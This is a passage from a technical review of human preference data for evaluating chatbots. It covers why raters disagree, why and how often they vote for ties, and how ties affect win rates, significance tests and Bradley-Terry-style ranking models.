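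These shares are hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten Prolific workers repeated 75 comparisons after three days, all ones in which they had originally preferred A or B. They chose the same response 68% of the time, or 74% where they had called it much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The workers were comparing responses to their own past questions, so they were judging what they would like to receive.

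If each vote matches a person's lasting preference with probability p, two votes by that person on the same comparison agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 68% implies that p is 0.80. If four people had identical preferences and voted with this reliability, any two of them would agree only 68% of the time, and 59% of comparisons would have at least one dissenting vote. This calculation ignores ties, and the 68% comes from ten people doing a different task. Still, a large share of split votes is not enough to prove that people want different things.

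Bai and colleagues' results also suggest that some of the disagreement was noise. Their largest reward model, trained on the crowd workers' votes, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, as one would expect if errors in individual votes partly cancelled out during training.

### What raters disagree about

Zhang and colleagues also read examples of diverging preferences to find out why the raters disagreed. They developed a list of causes from 100 examples in each dataset, and three of the researchers then labelled 50 new examples from each. A disagreement could have several causes. The table leaves out two causes that applied to 5% of examples or fewer.

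| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Personal taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Whether to refuse on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

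In one example, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response was 356 words long and the other 53, so careful raters might disagree about which was better. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than mistakes.

The researchers inferred these causes from the responses, without asking the raters. Many pairs of chatbot responses differ in length, so the researchers could easily attribute a disagreement to length even if one rater had voted at random. They agreed only moderately with each other about the causes, with a kappa just below 0.6. The list is good evidence of what could reasonably divide raters, but weaker evidence of why these raters disagreed.

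Ordinary reward models predicted about as large a lead for the winning response when raters were divided as when they agreed, even if trained on every vote instead of only the majority labels. Zhang and colleagues did better with a model that predicts a range of scores for each response, with a wide range for one that some people love and others dislike. LLM judges also consistently picked a winner when people were divided, which penalised chatbots for asking what an ambiguous prompt meant.

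### Crowd workers compared with experts

Two crowd workers and two experts rated every comparison in MultiPref, so researchers can compare the two pools. *Whose Gold?*, from August 2026, focuses on the 2,885 comparisons in which the two crowd workers agreed with each other and the two experts did too. The pools still gave different labels on 23.6% of these comparisons, including 9.2% on which they chose opposite winners. In the other disagreements, one pool chose a winner and the other a tie.

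Across the full dataset, the two experts rating each comparison disagreed 50.1% of the time. The paper found similar disagreement in another dataset, MT-Bench, between the benchmark's creators and the experts they recruited. Their labels differed on 30.5% of 246 items, and they chose opposite winners on 8.5%.

These percentages could arise even if experts and crowd workers think alike. Suppose all four raters come from a single population in which, on every comparison, 65% would choose one response, 15% the other and 20% a tie. When two random pairs of raters are each unanimous, the pairs will give different labels 23% of the time and pick opposite winners 8% of the time. Any two raters will disagree about half the time. These rates are quite close to the published figures.

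Some real comparisons divide raters more than others, so the toy example doesn't show that the expert and crowd pools are the same. Researchers could test whether they are with the existing data by regrouping the four raters into mixed pairs, each with one expert and one crowd worker, and repeating the count. If the mixed pairs differed just as often, expertise would not explain the differences.

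The two pools ranked the six models in the same order, but *Whose Gold?* warns against relying much on this. Changing the pool moved a model's win rate by up to 2.8 percentage points, and the difference between two models' shifts had a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The two closest models were only 0.8 points apart, so they had a 38% chance of swapping places.

Ten models spread evenly over the same range of win rates would be 2.2 points apart. By the same method, each pair of neighbours would have about a 20% chance of swapping, and the chance that at least one of the nine pairs swaps would be 86%. This assumes that the models' shifts are independent and follow a bell curve, which the researcher could check on only six models. The 86% is the chance of any change in the order, such as seventh and eighth place swapping, not the chance of a new winner.

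The choice of rater pool also affects how accurate an LLM judge appears. *Whose Gold?* tested three judges, and all of them agreed more often with the crowd workers' majority labels than with the experts', by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. The first judge matched the crowd workers 53.8% of the time and the experts 46.9%. A developer could therefore make a judge look more accurate by checking it against crowd workers instead of experts. The reason for the difference is unknown. The judges' developers may have trained them on crowd workers' votes, but the paper does not test this.

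### The argument that votes are not real preferences

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should find out whether votes express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or made up their minds on the spot.

Their evidence comes from two datasets of scores. In PRISM, one person scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers found 44 cases in which one person's scores for an identical response differed by at least 15 points. They judged that 57% of these cases reflected no real preference and 32% reflected preferences formed on the spot. These percentages cover only the inconsistent cases, so they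 do not show that most votes reflect no real preference.

In PluriHarms, people scored how harmful a prompt was from 0 to 100. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the same request in different words. Across three pairs of prompts with the same meaning, 16.7% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points. When the researchers removed the least consistent raters, the majority view of whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

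That last result may be partly an artefact of the scale. The more consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, which Ghafouri and colleagues take to mean that inconsistency makes judgments more permissive. But someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so removing inconsistent raters will tend to keep the harshest ones.

In Wu's experiment, 50 Prolific workers chose the better of two responses and then explained their choice on a new page. In four trials per person, Wu secretly replaced the chosen response with the rejected one on the new page. Workers failed to notice 91% of the swaps, and many defended the response they had rejected. One worker chose an explanation of why people associate the planet Venus with Lucifer, then praised the other response as "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors.

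This result reflects memory as well as preference. The page showed only one response, without its A or B label, and the workers were reading unfamiliar text they had no personal reason to remember. Some workers who did not report a swap still gave reasons that fitted their original choice. A person can have a good reason for a choice and still forget a minute later which text they chose.

Unstable individual votes can still add up to a stable overall result, and this is the best reply to Ghafouri and colleagues. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares ways of placing advertisements in chatbot responses, repeatedly split its human votes into random halves. The overall preferences in the two halves had a reliability of 0.966 or 0.975, depending on whether the advertisements were labelled. If the votes had been pure guesswork, the halves would not have matched. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept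 that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

The reply works best for overall results, although a bias that most raters share would be just as repeatable. Developers who train on single votes can take little reassurance from it. When Wu reversed 30% of a dataset's labels, this damaged a reward model much more if the labels came from the closest comparisons than if they came from the clearest ones. People are also least consistent on close comparisons.

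### The argument that disagreement is legitimate

Other researchers worry about the opposite mistake, treating sincere differences as noise. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about when Malaysia became independent. The answer could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. A majority label would keep one answer and mark the other as worse.

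In one study, 20 Malaysians judged whether each response was acceptable instead of choosing a winner. Three people judged three responses to each of 107 prompts. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses had majority support, so picking one winner would have discarded a response that most raters accepted.

However, participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had accepted that share at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The observed 79% shows that a response can lose a vote and still be acceptable, but it cannot show that the extra responses represented distinct points of view. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of distinct views, since some gave coherent local or practical grounds for accepting a response that lost.

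In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses to invented mental health messages on eight factors. Their agreement was measured by the intraclass correlation, which is near 1 if raters distinguish good responses from bad ones in the same way. It was between 0.087 and 0.295, below the common minimum of 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where one might hope for the clearest professional consensus.

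In interviews, one psychiatrist described putting safety first, another described trying to keep the person engaged, and the third described paying particular attention to culture. Their scores also differed in consistent directions, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, which random errors would not produce.

Some of the gap may arise because some psychiatrists score more strictly than others, a difference that would cancel out if each psychiatrist compared two responses. The explanations they gave in interviews may also be unreliable, since Wu found that people can fluently justify choices they never made. Still, it is hard to dismiss experts as careless when their scores differ consistently and they can describe an approach that fits the difference.

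Disagreement can also reflect differences between groups of raters. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), Petrova, Gordon and Blindow recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK to compare 28 models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older group.

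These participants chose their own topics of conversation, so younger and older people may have preferred different models because they asked for different things, rather than because they wanted different answers to the same question. A company choosing a model for older customers would care about either explanation. Only wanting different answers to the same question is a difference in values, and testing for it would require both groups to rate the same responses.

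The best reply to the argument from plurality is that disagreement counts as a difference in values only if the people on each side give the same answer when asked again and still disagree after the researcher has clarified the question. Ghafouri and colleagues add that adapting a chatbot to each person's preferences makes no sense if those preferences change from day to day. Even a stable difference is not always legitimate. If a third of raters consistently but wrongly believe that the US has 270 electors, the researcher should correct the label rather than preserve their view.

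Nobody has run these tests on most preference data, so neither argument has been ruled out. The plurality argument is most convincing for length, tone and how much risk to accept, where people can understand each other and still disagree. When the two responses are similar, unsettled preferences are at least as likely an explanation.

### Language models that agree with careful coders

Clearer instructions can remove much of the disagreement between raters. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated text-labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a text was about fiscal policy. The three researchers, all PhD students, labelled 100 texts per study without discussing them. In one task, their alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 after they rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed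 cases. If they had treated the original disagreement as a difference in values, they would have left the unclear instructions in place.

Thirteen language models and 165 crowd workers received the same instructions. In the seven studies where the researchers agreed most with each other, their average alpha was 0.61. Every model except the oldest had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with the researchers. Crowd workers agreed with the researchers considerably less than the models did.

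The models also did worse on texts that people disagreed about. In those seven studies, when two of the researchers agreed on a text, the models matched the third 89% of the time on average. When the two disagreed, the average fell to 66%. Crowd workers also disagreed more on these texts, which suggests that the texts or the instructions were ambiguous.

A researcher who wants consistent labels under written rules now has good reason to prefer a recent language model to an unscreened crowd worker. This doesn't prove that the models were right, because they were compared with three people from similar academic backgrounds, and a model that shares those people's blind spots would score well. The researchers also used GPT-5.5 to help write the instructions, which may have suited language models, although the main findings held in three studies with the original instructions.

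A language model that labels texts accurately may still be unable to replace raters when the question is what people want. A careful reader can use a definition to decide whether a text is about fiscal policy, but may not know which of two responses someone else would prefer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, an LLM judge saw each user's question, both responses and personal details the user had supplied. Even when the user had called one response much better, the judge picked that response only 59.6% of the time.

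## Why raters vote for a tie, and how often

A rater can vote for a tie because both answers seemed excellent or because they read neither, so researchers need to know why raters chose ties before they can interpret a tie rate.

### What one tie button can record

| Why the rater chose a tie | Example | What the vote is evidence about |
|---|---|---|
| Both good | Asked what Ninette de Valois did professionally, both responses say ballet | The models |
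| Both bad | Both responses refuse to explain how to sharpen a kitchen knife | The models, judged by this rater's standard |
| Different but balanced | One response gives two routes to a campus, and the other gives one route but is quicker to read | The models and the rater's priorities |
| Difference too small to see | Two long cover letters differ by one awkward sentence | The models, and how closely the rater read |
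| Criterion doesn't apply | The rater must say which of two soup recipes is less harmful | The prompt |
| Unable to judge | The responses give different tax allowances, and the rater knows neither figure | The rater |
| Saving effort | The rater clicks "tie" five seconds after two 500-word essays appear | The rater |

The ballet question comes from *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024), a paper on training models with ties. GPT-4 gave both responses the same score, although their wording and order differed. Most users would be equally happy with either.

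The campus responses are also tied for this rater, even though someone in a hurry would prefer one and someone on a tight budget the other. To separate these two kinds of tie, Pan and colleagues gave LLM judges one label for responses that are equal on every criterion and another for responses whose advantages conflict. When several people vote, most should call interchangeable responses a tie, but they should often choose A or B when the advantages conflict.

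The soup recipes are equally harmless, so the rater is right to vote for a tie, but that vote is no evidence of how either model would respond to a dangerous request.

### Tie rates in published data

*ResponseRank* reports that 26.3% of votes in MultiPref were ties, even though raters could also call a response only slightly better. Ties were less common in the 13,952 comparisons between written arguments that Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) used to test LLM judges in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*. Mechanical Turk workers called a tie 14% to 18% of the time, depending on whether the question was about an argument's logic, its persuasiveness or its contribution to settling a disagreement. Only one worker judged each pair, so the data cannot show whether a second worker would have called the same ties.

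The published rates for Arena vary much more, although they all come from one website. Visitors can vote for A, B, a tie, or "both are bad". The figures below come from four papers: *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Guo and colleagues); *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026); *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025); and *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024).

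| Source | What it counted | Tie rate |
|---|---|---|
| *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* | Median of 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes each | 11.4% |
| Chen and colleagues | Votes from May 2023 to August 2024, "tie" button only | 18.7% |
| *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* | 1.37 million comparisons up to September 2024 | 20.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | An early public dataset | 29.4% |
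| Tang and colleagues | Three datasets, including image and web search tasks | 30–40% |

Much of the spread probably comes from whether studies count "both are bad" as a tie. Chen and colleagues found that 17.0% of votes were "both are bad". Adding these to the 18.7% gives a tie rate of about 36%, in the middle of the range that Tang and colleagues report. Excluding them gives 18.7 / 83.0, or about 23%, close to the 20.4% in the table.

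The 11.4% tie rate is low partly because the models were unevenly matched. In the typical pair, the stronger model won about 82% of decisive votes. The rate is also a median across pairs of models rather than the share of all votes that were ties, so any comparison between a new study and "the Arena tie rate" depends on which figure is used.

### Why harmlessness should tie most

The best evidence on how tie rates vary by criterion comes from Petrova and colleagues' comparison of 28 models. Participants voted for a tie 65% of the time on "Trust, Ethics & Safety" but only 10% of the time on the overall winner. Pan and colleagues' counts from a later release of the data imply a similar tie rate for the overall winner, 11.8%.

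This gap also suggests that participants did not simply pick a favourite and mark it as better on everything, since the two tie rates would then have been about the same. But the 65% does not measure harmlessness alone, because the question combined safety with trust. Some participants may have voted for a tie because they could not tell which model deserved more trust.

MultiPref's 26.3% tie rate is for the overall vote. The separate votes on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness are public, so researchers can count the ties for each. Harmlessness should have the most ties, because most prompts give a model little opportunity to do harm, while nearly all let it be more or less helpful.

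Suppose raters call a tie on harm 98% of the time for ordinary prompts and 40% of the time for risky ones. With the same models and raters, the overall tie rate will be 95% if five prompts in 100 are risky and 69% if 50 are. Reports of harmlessness tie rates therefore need to describe the prompts and, preferably, give separate figures for ordinary and risky ones.

Risky prompts can also produce many ties. If two models refuse to explain how to build a bomb, most raters will consider the responses equally harmless. The most informative prompts for comparing harm are those that models might answer differently, such as the question about cleaning products.

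### Close models, similar answers and easy prompts

Evenly matched models should tie more often, and *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* supports this. Among the six model pairs with a preference margin of 0.10 or less, the median tie rate was 21.1%, nearly twice the median of 11.4% for all 34 pairs. Across all pairs, the correlation between tie rate and preference margin was −0.575. Both results are imprecise because they rest on so few pairs, and the usual 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.76 to −0.29.

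Tang and colleagues found that ties in 106,000 Arena votes were about equally common however far apart the two models' ratings were, except in the tenth of contests with the largest rating gaps, where ties were 4% to 11% less likely.

The prompt mattered more. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity on a scale from 0 to 5. Compared with other prompts, ties were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. If the tie rate on other prompts were 35%, the rate on the easiest would be about 48%. A plausible explanation is that almost any model can answer an easy question, and two correct answers to an objective question will be similar. However, the difficulty and subjectivity ratings are estimates from a single language model.

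The two findings may be compatible. The 34 pairs included some very unequal ones, so the closeness of the two models had more room to affect the tie rate. Two models can also have equal ratings because they give nearly identical answers and often tie. Or each may win half the time because one is better at code and the other at poetry, and ratings alone don't distinguish these cases.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) compared tie rates for similar and unrelated models across 1.8 million Arena votes. Counting both kinds of tie, visitors called a tie in 44% of votes between versions of the same model and 43% of votes between different sizes of one model generation, compared with 35% for unrelated models. The gap mostly remained when the researchers compared pairs whose scores were about equally close. Models whose answers used more similar wording also tied more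 often.

Yet when visitors did choose between related models, their votes were more one-sided than the models' overall scores predicted. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while the two models' results against other models predicted 60.3%. Bakshi and colleagues suggest that because near-copies differ in only a few details, voters either miss the difference or agree about which version is better. A new version can therefore be a real improvement even if it often ties with the old one.

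### How the answer options change the rate

How often raters vote for a tie depends partly on whether they are offered the option and how it is worded. PARIKSHA told raters to choose "Both are equal" only when necessary, which should produce fewer ties than inviting them to choose it whenever the responses seem equally good. Raters who slightly prefer A may also vote for a tie if the only alternative is a plain vote for A, but not if they can vote "A slightly better". Ties can still be common on a graded scale, as MultiPref's 26.3% tie rate shows.

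Some studies record certain kinds of tie separately. *CoArena* (2026), which compares AI agents that operate computers, gives "both unacceptable" its own label because it is a judgment about quality. In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023), raters marked chatbot responses as safe, unsafe or unsure, so people who could not decide did not have to call a response safe. Before the safety questions, they also said whether the conversation was understandable.

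A separate "both bad" button is useful, but raters' standards can change. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million Arena votes between models that had not changed since their release. The share of "both are bad" votes rose for all fourteen pairs of models that were often compared in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average. These extra votes replaced votes for a winner, while the share of ordinary ties stayed the same. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024.

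Chen and colleagues conclude that people became pickier as they got used to better AI. They found the same rise in "both bad" votes when they tracked individual voters by internet address. Voters wrote their own prompts, so the prompts may also have become harder. The researchers adjusted for language, topic and difficulty, but the data did not include the prompts. Either way, a "both bad" rate from 2023 is not directly comparable with one from 2024, even for the same two models.

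Scoring responses one at a time can produce ties that nobody chose. If a rater gives a 4 to 60% of responses and a 3 or a 5 to 20% each, two responses chosen at random will receive equal scores 44% of the time. Comparing responses directly can produce far fewer ties, at least when the judge is an LLM. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of responses both ways. When it scored each response from 0 to 100, 59.8% of pairs tied, partly because it used only about 20 different scores. When it compared the two responses directly, with "tie" as an allowed answer, 3.9% of pairs tied.

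Most of the ties that disappeared in the direct comparison had hidden a difference between the responses. In 3,662 pairs, GPT-5 gave both responses equal scores, but the reference scores favoured one. When GPT-5 compared the responses directly, it chose a winner in 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. People may respond less strongly to the change of format.

Splitting the tie option can change how often a judge picks a winner. Pan and colleagues replaced "tie" with the two labels described above for pairs of responses with conflicting advantages. Qwen3-8B, a small model, went from picking a winner 48.5% of the time to 100%, while Mistral-Small-24B fell from 55.9% to 28.2%. Researchers should therefore pilot new options on human raters instead of assuming that the options will only subdivide the same ties.

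### Telling the kinds of tie apart

Suppose 50 workers each judge 40 randomly assigned comparisons for helpfulness, and 500 of the 2,000 votes are ties. The researcher wants to know what those 500 votes mean.

Tie rate per worker is the easiest check because it needs no new data. The average is 25%, and chance alone would put about 95% of workers between 12% and 38%. A worker who called 32 ties out of 40, or 80%, is far outside that range. This worker could be saving effort, or could be careful and vote for A or B only when the difference is large.

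Planted comparisons help to decide between these explanations. If one response answers the question and the other is about a different subject, even a cautious rater should choose the first. Researchers can also include pairs of identical responses to catch raters who never vote for a tie. In a harmlessness study, the pair with a clear winner needs one plainly dangerous response, because a good recipe and an irrelevant response are equally harmless and a careful rater would correctly call them a tie.

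Repeating a comparison is less useful for detecting habitual tie votes than for catching random ones, since a rater who always clicks "tie" is perfectly consistent. It is more useful for investigating honest ties. If a rater calls a tie on Monday and chooses A on Thursday, the difference was probably barely noticeable to them, or they had no settled preference.

The time a worker spends on a vote is easy to record but also easy to misinterpret. *ResponseRank* describes quick choices as a frequent sign of a strong preference, but warns that people differ in speed and that some tasks take longer. It tested its use of response times only on simulated data. Researchers should compare a worker's ties with the same worker's decisive votes on responses of similar length. A five-second tie between two long essays suggests that the worker did not read them, but the same tie between "The capital of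 France is Paris" and "It's Paris" is reasonable. Slow ties are also ambiguous, because the worker may be weighing two good answers or struggling with an unfamiliar subject.

The most direct way to find out why a rater voted for a tie is to ask a follow-up question. The rater can say whether both responses were good, both were bad, each was better in a different way, there was no visible difference, the question did not apply, or they could not tell. If only ties lead to an extra question, raters will soon learn that voting for A or B is quicker. Votes for A or B therefore need a follow-up of similar length, such as whether the chosen response is acceptable as it stands. To save money, the researcher can ask these follow-ups on only a random fifth of comparisons.

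A forced-choice subsample shows whether tied responses differ in a way people can detect. The researcher takes 30 comparisons that most raters called a tie and asks ten new people to choose A or B on each. If everyone is guessing, two people judging the same comparison will agree half the time. If they agree 65% of the time, which corresponds to a typical split of about 77–23, they are responding to some difference between the responses. That difference could be quality or length, so the researcher should check whether the longer response usually won.

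Counting these votes separately for each comparison is important. If people clearly prefer System X on 15 prompts and System Y on the other 15, the total will be 50–50, as if nobody saw a difference. An even split on a single comparison can also hide opposing preferences, which repeating the question would help to reveal.

### Should raters be allowed to call a tie?

Without a tie option, raters have to reveal even faint preferences, and Landesberg's experiment suggests that these preferences can be useful. But a lazy worker who cannot click "tie" will click A or B instead, which is harder to detect.

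Whether forced choice saves money depends on how raters who would have chosen a tie vote instead. Suppose 26.3% of votes are ties, as in MultiPref, and one system wins 60% of the rest. By the rule of thumb given earlier, the researcher needs 263 decisive votes, or about 357 votes in total.

| If people who would have called a tie must choose | System's overall win rate | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
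| They guess | 57.4% | 484 |
| They favour the better system 55% of the time | 58.7% | 349 |
| They favour it 60% of the time | 60.0% | 263 |

When raters guess, forced choice needs more ratings than allowing ties, because guesses pull the win rate towards 50%. In this example, the two methods need the same number of ratings at just under 55%. A forced-choice subsample in the pilot can show which row is closest to the truth, as long as raters don't choose based on length or tone.

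Forced choice also makes an LLM judge look less accurate than it is, because some of its apparent errors are on pairs where neither choice was wrong. If 26.3% of the human labels are coin flips, a judge that agrees with every real preference will match only 87% of the labels.

The argument for keeping ties in training data is that a forced winner can teach a model a distinction that people don't make. Guo and colleagues compared their tie-aware method with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. If a model already treats two tied responses as equally good, DPO still pushes it towards the one labelled "preferred", while the tie-aware method doesn't change the model. In tests on two models, with ties making up as much as 30% of the training data, the tie-aware method predicted preferences better.

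That experiment supports human tie votes only indirectly. Its "ties" were pairs with equal quality scores in an existing dataset, and the method also beat DPO when the training data had no ties, so some of the benefit came from something other than ties. But Zhang and colleagues found the same underlying problem in human data, using MultiPref comparisons that most raters had called a tie. A widely used reward model gave its favoured response an average 76% chance of winning these comparisons, not far below the 84% it gave when raters agreed on a winner. The average has to be above 50%, because the calculation always uses the response the model favours, but 76% is still high for pairs that most raters could not separate.

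Keeping the tie option, split up as in the model question set, is better for most studies. Forced choice can work well when researchers know from a pilot that the responses differ on the criterion and they need to rank systems that are close in quality. It works poorly for harmlessness on ordinary prompts, because raters would have to pick the more harmful response even when both are harmless, as with two soup recipes.

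## Counting ties: win rates, tests and ranking models

Suppose three raters compare System X with System Y on each of 100 prompts. Of their 300 votes, 60 are for X, 30 are for Y and 210 are ties. A paper could truthfully report X's win rate as 67% if it leaves out ties, 55% if it counts each tie as half a win, or 20% if it divides X's wins by all votes. The choice greatly affects how large X's lead looks but has little effect on whether the lead is statistically significant.

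### What each win rate measures

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive win rate | 60 / 90 | 66.7% | When a rater sees a difference, how often do they prefer X? |
| Half-credit win rate | (60 + 105) / 300 | 55% | How often would X win if a coin toss settled every tie? |
| Difference in wins | 60/300 − 30/300 | 10 points | In 100 votes, how many more does X win than Y? |

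The half-credit win rate is always 50% plus half the difference in wins, so these two measures carry the same information. The decisive win rate leaves out how often raters saw a difference at all. The tie rate links the two win rates:

half-credit win rate − 50% = preference margin × (1 − tie rate)

Here that is 16.7 × 0.30 = 5 points.

Now suppose another study finds 200 wins for X, 100 losses and no ties. The decisive win rate is 66.7% again, so either result could be reported as X winning two thirds of the time. But the half-credit win rate is now also 66.7%, and the difference in wins is 33 points instead of 10. If users are like the raters, someone who switches from Y to X will notice a difference every time according to the second study, but less than a third of the time according to the first.

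The choice of measure can also change which system ranks higher. Suppose System Z is also compared with Y and has 150 wins, 90 losses and 60 ties. X has a higher decisive win rate than Z (66.7% against 62.5%), but Z has a higher half-credit win rate (60% against 55%) because raters saw a difference far more often between Z and Y than between X and Y. A developer deciding which system to release would usually care more about the half-credit figure, since users will also encounter cases where the systems tie.

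Some papers report how often a system "matched or beat" its rival. This rate can sound overwhelming even when the rival's is nearly as high, because ties count for both systems. For example, if X wins 20% of votes, Y wins 10% and 70% are ties, X matches or beats Y in 90% of votes, and Y matches or beats X in 80%. Researchers should publish the number of wins, losses and ties, because readers can calculate every rate from them.

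### Testing whether X is really ahead

The sign test uses only the decisive votes. If raters had no preference between the systems overall, each decisive vote would be like a coin toss, and X would win about 45 of the 90, with a standard deviation of √90 / 2 = 4.74. X won 60:

z = (60 − 45) / 4.74 = 3.2

Equal systems would produce a gap this large, in either direction, only about twice in 1,000 studies.

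To test the half-credit win rate, the researcher scores each vote 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The 300 scores have a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.269, so the standard error is 0.269 / √300 = 0.0155. The 95% confidence interval is 55% plus or minus 3 points, and the mean is again 3.2 standard errors from 50%.

The two tests agree because a tie adds nothing to X's lead and almost nothing to the chance variation in that lead. The sign test's z can also be written as (wins − losses) / √(wins + losses), which doesn't include ties. If the study had collected another 1,000 ties, z would still be about 3.2 and the decisive win rate would still be 66.7%, but the half-credit win rate would have fallen to 51.2%.

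| | 60 wins, 30 losses, 210 ties | 200 wins, 100 losses, no ties |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive win rate (95% interval) | 66.7% ± 9.7 | 66.7% ± 5.3 |
| Half-credit win rate (95% interval) | 55.0% ± 3.0 | 66.7% ± 5.3 |
| Difference in wins (95% interval) | 10.0 ± 6.1 points | 33.3 ± 10.7 points |
| z from the sign test | 3.2 | 5.8 |

The half-credit test is easy to get wrong. A researcher who splits the ties and tests 165 wins out of 300 against 50% in an ordinary calculator for percentages will get a z of 1.7, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. The calculator counts the 210 ties as 105 votes for X and 105 for Y, and so adds the random variation of 210 coin tosses, even though the ties were split evenly by rule.

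### Several votes on one prompt or by one worker

These calculations assume 300 independent votes, but the study has three votes on each of 100 prompts. If the three raters always agreed, the study would contain only 100 independent results: 20 wins, 10 losses and 70 ties. The sign test would then give a z of 10 / √30 = 1.8, and the difference would no longer be significant.

Clustered standard errors allow for this. For the half-credit win rate, the researcher subtracts the mean (0.55) from every vote's score, adds up the results within each prompt, and then calculates:

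clustered standard error = √(sum of the squared prompt totals) / number of votes

If raters always agree, a prompt that X wins has a total of 3 × 0.45 = 1.35, a prompt that Y wins has −1.65, and a tied prompt has −0.15. The standard error is then 0.027, and the interval widens from ±3.0 to ±5.3 points, which includes 50%. If votes on the same prompt are unrelated, the interval stays at about ±3.0 points, and real studies fall between these two cases.

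The same calculation works for workers. If 20 workers cast 15 votes each and votes by the same worker have a correlation of 0.05, the earlier formula for effective votes gives an interval of about ±4.0 points. To allow for prompts and workers together, the researcher can add the squared standard errors clustered by prompt and by worker, then subtract the ordinary squared standard error, provided no worker voted twice on the same prompt. Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are only 20 or so clusters, so a study with few workers needs extra caution.

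Outsiders often can't do this with public data. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analysed about 89,000 Arena votes from a release that does not identify voters, although one person may have voted many times. An earlier release included a scrambled version of each voter's network address, which let Chen and colleagues follow individual voters. Addresses identify people imperfectly, since a whole office may share one.

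### The Bradley-Terry model

A win rate is enough to compare two systems. A leaderboard may have a hundred, and many pairs will have met only a few times or never. The Bradley-Terry model gives each system a strength, here x for System X and y for System Y, and assumes:

P(X beats Y) = x / (x + y)

The reward-model formula at the start is the same model, with a response's strength equal to exp(score). The model is useful because it can combine results. If X beats Z two times for every loss, and Z beats Y three times for every loss, the model predicts that X will beat Y six times for every loss, or 86% of the time. Software searches for the strengths that make all the recorded votes most probable.

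The Bradley-Terry model does not allow for ties. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) lists three common ways to handle them, called "forget", "spread" and "add". With only two systems, the estimated strength ratio is the ratio of their wins. The last column converts this ratio to Arena's scale, where a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

| What happens to a tie | Wins for X and Y | Strength ratio | Rating gap |
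|---|---|---|---|
| Forget: neither system gets anything | 60 and 30 | 2.00 | 120 points |
| Spread: each gets half a win | 165 and 135 | 1.22 | 35 points |
| Add: each gets a whole win | 270 and 240 | 1.13 | 20 points |

All three rows are based on the same 300 votes. In *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) call "spread" a common heuristic and consider a model that includes ties more natural.

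### Two models that include ties

**Davidson's model**, from 1970, adds a number v that makes ties more or less common:

- P(X wins) = x / (x + y + v√(xy))
- P(Y wins) = y / (x + y + v√(xy))
- P(tie) = v√(xy) / (x + y + v√(xy))

All three probabilities have the same denominator, so it cancels when one is divided by another. Dividing X's wins by Y's gives x/y = 60/30 = 2. Dividing the ties by the square root of the product of the two systems' wins leaves only v, so v = 210 / √(60 × 30) = 4.95. As a check, strengths of 2 and 1 make v√(xy) equal to 7 and the denominator equal to 10, so the model predicts 20% wins, 10% losses and 70% ties, which matches the observed results.

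**The Rao-Kupper model**, from 1967, has a threshold t of at least 1:

- P(X wins) = x / (x + ty)
- P(Y wins) = y / (y + tx)
- P(tie) = whatever remains

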